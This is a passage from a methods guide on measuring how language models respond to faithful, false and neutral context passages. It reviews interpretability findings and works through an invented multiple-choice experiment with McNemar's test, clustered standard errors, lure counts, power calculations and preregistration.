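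The format of a prompt can affect the results too. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) used patching to find the heads that help a model give antonyms, then added those heads' outputs to a new prompt about the word "salty". Outputs from open-ended English questions raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 points. Outputs from multiple-choice questions instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, so the heads carried the format of the questions along with the idea of an antonym.

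#### Pathways and word meanings

Paraselli and colleagues investigated why false statements influenced vision-language models more when a prompt named its subject than when it showed a picture of the subject. When they blocked the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement, the models shifted strongly towards the remembered fact for named subjects. They then kept the block in place but restored the feed-forward outputs at those tokens to their values from the unblocked run, and most of the shift disappeared. The false statement therefore seems to suppress the feed-forward networks that would otherwise recall the fact. For pictured subjects, the block had little effect. They suggest that the models recognize a picture too late for the suppression to work.

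*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) studied a conflict over a word's meaning. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a related word. The new definition supports "forest", while the usual meaning supports "hospital". A matched prompt replaces "doctor" with a word that has no strong associations here, such as "class". In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the log-probability of "forest" exceeded that of "hospital" by 16.8 with "class" but only 8.0 with "doctor". The model preferred "forest" either way, so comparing only its answers would have shown no effect. The average effect was in the same direction in all 11 models tested.

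Wang ran the patching experiment on five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, using opposites, such as a rule that "small" means "big". Copying activations from the matched prompt at three words (the defined word, its new meaning and the word in the question) gave recoveries of 0.92 to 1.06. In three of the models, the patch was in layer 2 or 3, where copying the defined word's activation comes close to replacing the word itself, so the results from layers 12 and 15 in the other two models are more informative.

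In the control, which used activations from a different item, recovery fell to between −0.58 and −4.16. The separate logits show why. In Gemma-2-2B, the matched patch lowered the logit of the usual associate by 3.7 and barely changed that of the new meaning. The mismatched patch lowered the usual associate's logit by 5.8, but it also lowered the new meaning's logit by 8.0. An experimenter who looked only at the usual associate's logit would have judged the mismatched patch more successful.

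Wang also kept the matched activations for the defined word and the question, and replaced only those for the new meaning with activations from another item. Recovery fell in all 142 cases, so the activation at that word matters. It isn't clear what the activation contributes, because the other item usually had a different new meaning. Recovery may have fallen because the patch broke the link between "small" and "big", or because it introduced the wrong word. Wang notes that separating these explanations would require a donor item with the same new meaning.

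## A complete comparison worked through with numbers

Many of the experiments described so far lack a measurement that would help explain their results, such as a no-context baseline, a run with a neutral text, or a count of the lures chosen. The example below includes all three and uses invented data.

An experimenter takes 100 encyclopedia articles about well-known structures and writes four multiple-choice questions on each, 400 in total. The options are the correct answer, the lure and two other wrong answers. One model answers every question under four conditions, in separate requests. A short program can score the answers, so the experiment doesn't need an LLM judge, which might favor one condition.

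### Making the four texts

To produce the faithful passage, a second model reads the article and writes a short text that states the answer, and a person checks it. The experimenter then asks the same model the question several times without the article and keeps one of its wrong answers as the lure. To produce the hallucinated passage, the experimenter replaces the correct answer with the lure. The two passages then differ only in the answer, and the false answer is a mistake that a model really made.

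The writer model produces a neutral text of the same length that describes another aspect of the structure and mentions none of the options. The table shows shortened texts for the question about when the Forth Bridge opened.

| Condition | Text | Accuracy | Rival explanation this run helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | none | 70% | The model's answers come from memory or guessing |
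| Neutral | The Forth Bridge carries a railway across the Firth of Forth. | 72% | Any added text would have the same effect |
| Faithful | The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. | 76% | The length, style or source of the hallucinated text causes the change |
| Hallucinated | The Forth Bridge opened in 1894. | 64% | (the condition under test) |

Wang and colleagues built MisleadQA with several checks that would also suit this experiment. They dropped items if the replacement left a mention of the correct answer, broke the grammar or made the passage contradict itself. They also spread the correct answer and the lure evenly over the option letters, in case a model favors one letter. Two language models flagged 266 items for possible faults, and a person then inspected those items and excluded 64.

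The experimenter keeps all 400 questions, because filtering them by the model's prior knowledge or by their outcomes would change what the comparison measures. The design still confounds falsehood with conflict with memory, since a false claim about a real bridge also contradicts what the model remembers. Only a version with fictitious bridges could separate the two effects.

### The paired result

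The table compares the faithful and hallucinated runs question by question.

| | Right with hallucinated text | Wrong with hallucinated text |
|---|---|---|
| Right with faithful text | 220 | 84 |
| Wrong with faithful text | 36 | 60 |

The model got 304 questions right with faithful text (76%) and 256 with hallucinated text (64%), so H minus F is −12 points.

*McNemar's test* estimates how easily chance could produce this difference. It uses only the 120 questions that the model got right in one run and wrong in the other. If the two texts had the same effect, each of these questions would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The expected split would be 60 to 60, with a variance of 120 × ½ × ½ = 30. The statistic is the squared distance from the expected count, divided by the variance:

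(84 − 60)² / 30 = 19.2

For any two counts b and c, this equals (b − c)² / (b + c). Chance alone would produce a value of 19.2 or more about once in 80,000 experiments. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, uses exact coin-toss probabilities when b + c is less than 25. Otherwise, it subtracts 1 from the difference between the counts before squaring it, which gives 18.4 here.

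The experimenter also needs to know how precise the 12-point estimate is. Let dᵢ be the score on question i with hallucinated text minus the score with faithful text. It is −1 on 84 questions, +1 on 36 and 0 on the rest. Its variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

120/400 − 0.12² = 0.2856

The paired standard error is √(0.2856 / 400), or 2.7 points. An experimenter who ignored the pairing would add the variances of the two separate scores and get

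√((0.76 × 0.24 + 0.64 × 0.36) / 400) = 3.2 points

It may seem odd that the model got 36 questions right only with hallucinated text, since that text supports a wrong answer. A second run with the same faithful text would help explain them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, comparing two samples from one model. Suppose that the two faithful runs disagree on 64 questions, with 34 right only in the first run and 30 right only in the second. Random variation in the model's answers could then account for most of the 36, but not for the 84.

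### Four questions per article

The 2.7-point error is calculated as if the 400 questions were independent, but they come in groups of four, each about one bridge. The model's answers may follow the false claims in all four questions about an obscure bridge and in none of the four about a famous one, whose details it is more likely to have learned in training.

Suppose that the differences dᵢ for two questions on the same article have a correlation of 0.3. Each question then adds its own variance to the total, plus 0.3 times that variance for each of the three other questions on the article. The total variance grows by a factor of

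1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9

and the standard error grows to 2.7 × √1.9, or about 3.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for H minus F, which extends 1.96 standard errors each way, runs from about −19 to −5 points. McNemar's test assumes independence too. Dividing its statistic by 1.9 gives about 10, which chance would produce about once in 700 experiments instead of once in 80,000.

An experimenter with real data wouldn't have to guess the correlation. A formula given by Miller computes the clustered error directly from the differences, where d̄ is their average:

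clustered error = (1/n) × √(Σ over articles of (Σ within the article of (dᵢ − d̄))²)

If the deviations within an article tend to have the same sign, they add up before the sum is squared, and the error grows. Another way to estimate the error is to draw whole articles at random, with replacement, and recompute H minus F many times. Tighidet and colleagues resampled their documents this way, and Wang and colleagues resampled groups of related questions.

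The correction can be much larger than in this example. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of a leaderboard. Four were too small for the test to detect reliably, and this rose to six when Kotawala accounted for the grouping of questions by subject.

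### How much is help and how much is harm

Using the neutral-text run as the baseline splits the 12 points into a gain from accurate text and a loss from false text. Using the no-text run instead gives a different split.

| Reference | Gain from faithful text | Loss from hallucinated text |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text (72%) | 4 | 8 |
| No text (70%) | 6 | 6 |

Adding neutral text raised accuracy by 2 points, although it contained nothing about the answer. Comparisons with the no-text baseline therefore overstate the benefit of accurate content and understate the harm of false content. Neutral text is a better baseline for measuring the effect of the content, but the comparison with no text is more useful when deciding whether to add generated passages to a product.

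The gain from faithful text and the loss from hallucinated text are each less certain than their 12-point total. Suppose that, between faithful and neutral text, 56 questions are right only with faithful text and 40 only with neutral text. Suppose also that, between neutral and hallucinated text, 68 are right only with neutral text and 36 only with hallucinated text. With the same allowance for clustering, the gain is 4 points, give or take 6.6, and the loss is 8 points, give or take 6.8. The loss is probably real, but the gain could be zero. The loss exceeds the gain by 4 points, give or take about 11, so these data don't show that hallucinated text hurt accuracy more than faithful text helped it.

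The split also depends on the neutral text, as the two fillers in the capitals experiment showed. Repeating the neutral run with another kind of text would show whether the 72% is stable.

### Whether the model followed the false claim

The next table counts the answers in each condition, because an accuracy of 64% doesn't show which wrong answers the model gave. The last column includes replies that didn't choose an option.

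| Condition | Correct | Lure | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 280 | 40 | 80 |
| Neutral | 288 | 36 | 76 |
| Faithful | 304 | 28 | 68 |
| Hallucinated | 256 | 96 | 48 |

The model chose the lure on 24% of questions when given hallucinated text and on 9% when given neutral text. This 15-point rise is evidence that it followed the false claims.

Another model could have the same accuracy in every condition but choose the lure in only 48 of its 144 errors in the hallucinated run. H minus F would still be −12 points, and McNemar's statistic could still be 19.2. But choosing at random among the three wrong options would also produce about 48 lures, so the false passages would have disrupted this model's answers without leading it to adopt the claims in them.

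Accuracy can also understate how much a model follows a text. Between the neutral and hallucinated runs, the number of lures rose by 60, but correct answers fell by only 32. Other wrong answers fell by the remaining 28, which didn't affect accuracy.

### More runs or more questions

Running each question several times reduces the random variation in the model's answers but not the variation between questions. We can estimate the random part from the repeated faithful run. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one run. The two faithful runs disagreed on 16% of the questions, so the random variance is about 0.08 per run. If it is the same with hallucinated text, a faithful run and a hallucinated run together contribute 0.16 of the 0.2856.

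With K runs per question in each condition, and the same clustering as before, the variance of H minus F is

(0.383 + 0.16/K) / 400

The 0.383 comes from differences between questions and between articles, so more runs don't reduce it. The table compares three ways of collecting five times as many answers.

| Plan | Answers per condition | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 articles, 4 questions each, 1 run | 400 | 3.7 points |
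| 100 articles, 4 questions each, 5 runs | 2,000 | 3.2 points |
| 100 articles, 20 questions each, 1 run | 2,000 | 3.1 points |
| 500 articles, 4 questions each, 1 run | 2,000 | 1.6 points |

Treating the 2,000 answers from five runs as independent would give an error of 1.2 points, which is far too small. Adding questions about the same articles helps little more than adding runs, because the questions share whatever is unusual about those articles.

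Repeated runs are still worthwhile in some experiments. Wang found that, in paired comparisons of models, random variation in the answers was typically larger than variation between questions. Repeats are also useful when new questions are hard to write, since running the same questions again takes little effort. An experimenter who wants to know only how the model behaves on these 400 questions doesn't need a wider sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error, but a general claim about how a model uses context depends on it.

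Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to zero as a substitute for repeated runs, because it can increase the variance between questions. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across true/false questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every question scores exactly 0 or 1 and the variance between questions rises to 1/4. Repeats can't reduce it, because every run gives the same answers.

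The number of questions should come from a calculation made before the experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, an experimenter needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance × clustering factor / δ²

With 400 questions on 100 articles, the experiment can reliably detect differences of about 10 points (2.8 × 3.7) or more. That is enough to detect the 12-point effect, but confirming the 4-point gain from faithful text would take about 2,200 questions on 550 articles.

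Kotawala warns about a common mistake in this calculation. Many calculators assume two separate sets of questions and give the number needed for each set. Users may try to adjust for pairing by multiplying this number by one minus the correlation between the two scores. In Kotawala's example, this gives 515 questions when the comparison needs 1,028.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

A small decision about exclusions could remove the main result. Suppose that on 24 of the 84 questions that were right only with faithful text, the model's reply to the hallucinated text didn't choose an option. The analysis above counts these replies as wrong. An experimenter could reasonably drop those questions instead, which would leave 376 and change H minus F to

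(36 − 60) / 376 = −6.4 points

With clustering, the 95% interval would then include zero. Either rule is defensible, but an experimenter who chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the conclusion they prefer.

The choice of test can matter in the same way. In a comparison of two models that Kotawala examined, the approximate version of McNemar's test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact version gave 0.054, so only the approximate result fell below the usual 0.05 threshold.

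Researchers have even more freedom in choosing settings. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models' estimates drift towards a number mentioned beforehand, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. The results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction. Vaccaro recommends publishing a plan before collecting data, with the exact model version, the full prompts, the sampling settings, the main test, the rule for refusals and any pilot runs that shaped these choices.

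One objection is that a published plan doesn't help when experiments are this easy to run, since anyone can rerun them with other settings. Vaccaro replies that this ease makes the problem worse, because a researcher can try many versions and report one. Releasing the code lets others repeat the published version but doesn't reveal the discarded ones.

A researcher could also search for a favorable setup first and register it afterwards. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose running the registered experiment on the next suitable model released. They tested this on tasks with no true effect, such as finding AI-written reviews among peer reviews from 2020. In about 73% of cases, a setup that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next. This doesn't suit a study of one existing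 model, but the experimenter could similarly settle the prompts on a pilot set of articles and then run the real test on 100 new ones.

The two main comparisons in the plan for this experiment would be H minus F and the rise in lures from neutral to hallucinated text. Testing two comparisons makes a false result by chance more likely, so each interval needs a higher confidence level. Wang and colleagues used 97.5% intervals for their two main comparisons. Doing the same here would widen the interval for H minus F to about −20 to −4 points.

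The plan should also include several wordings of the prompt, because the 3.7-point error covers the choice of questions and articles and the randomness of the answers, but not the wording. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors in two applications were 53% to 70% too small when they ignored factors such as the choice of judge and the phrasing of the prompt. If the prompt has to change partway through, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises recording what changed, why, and how it affected the results.
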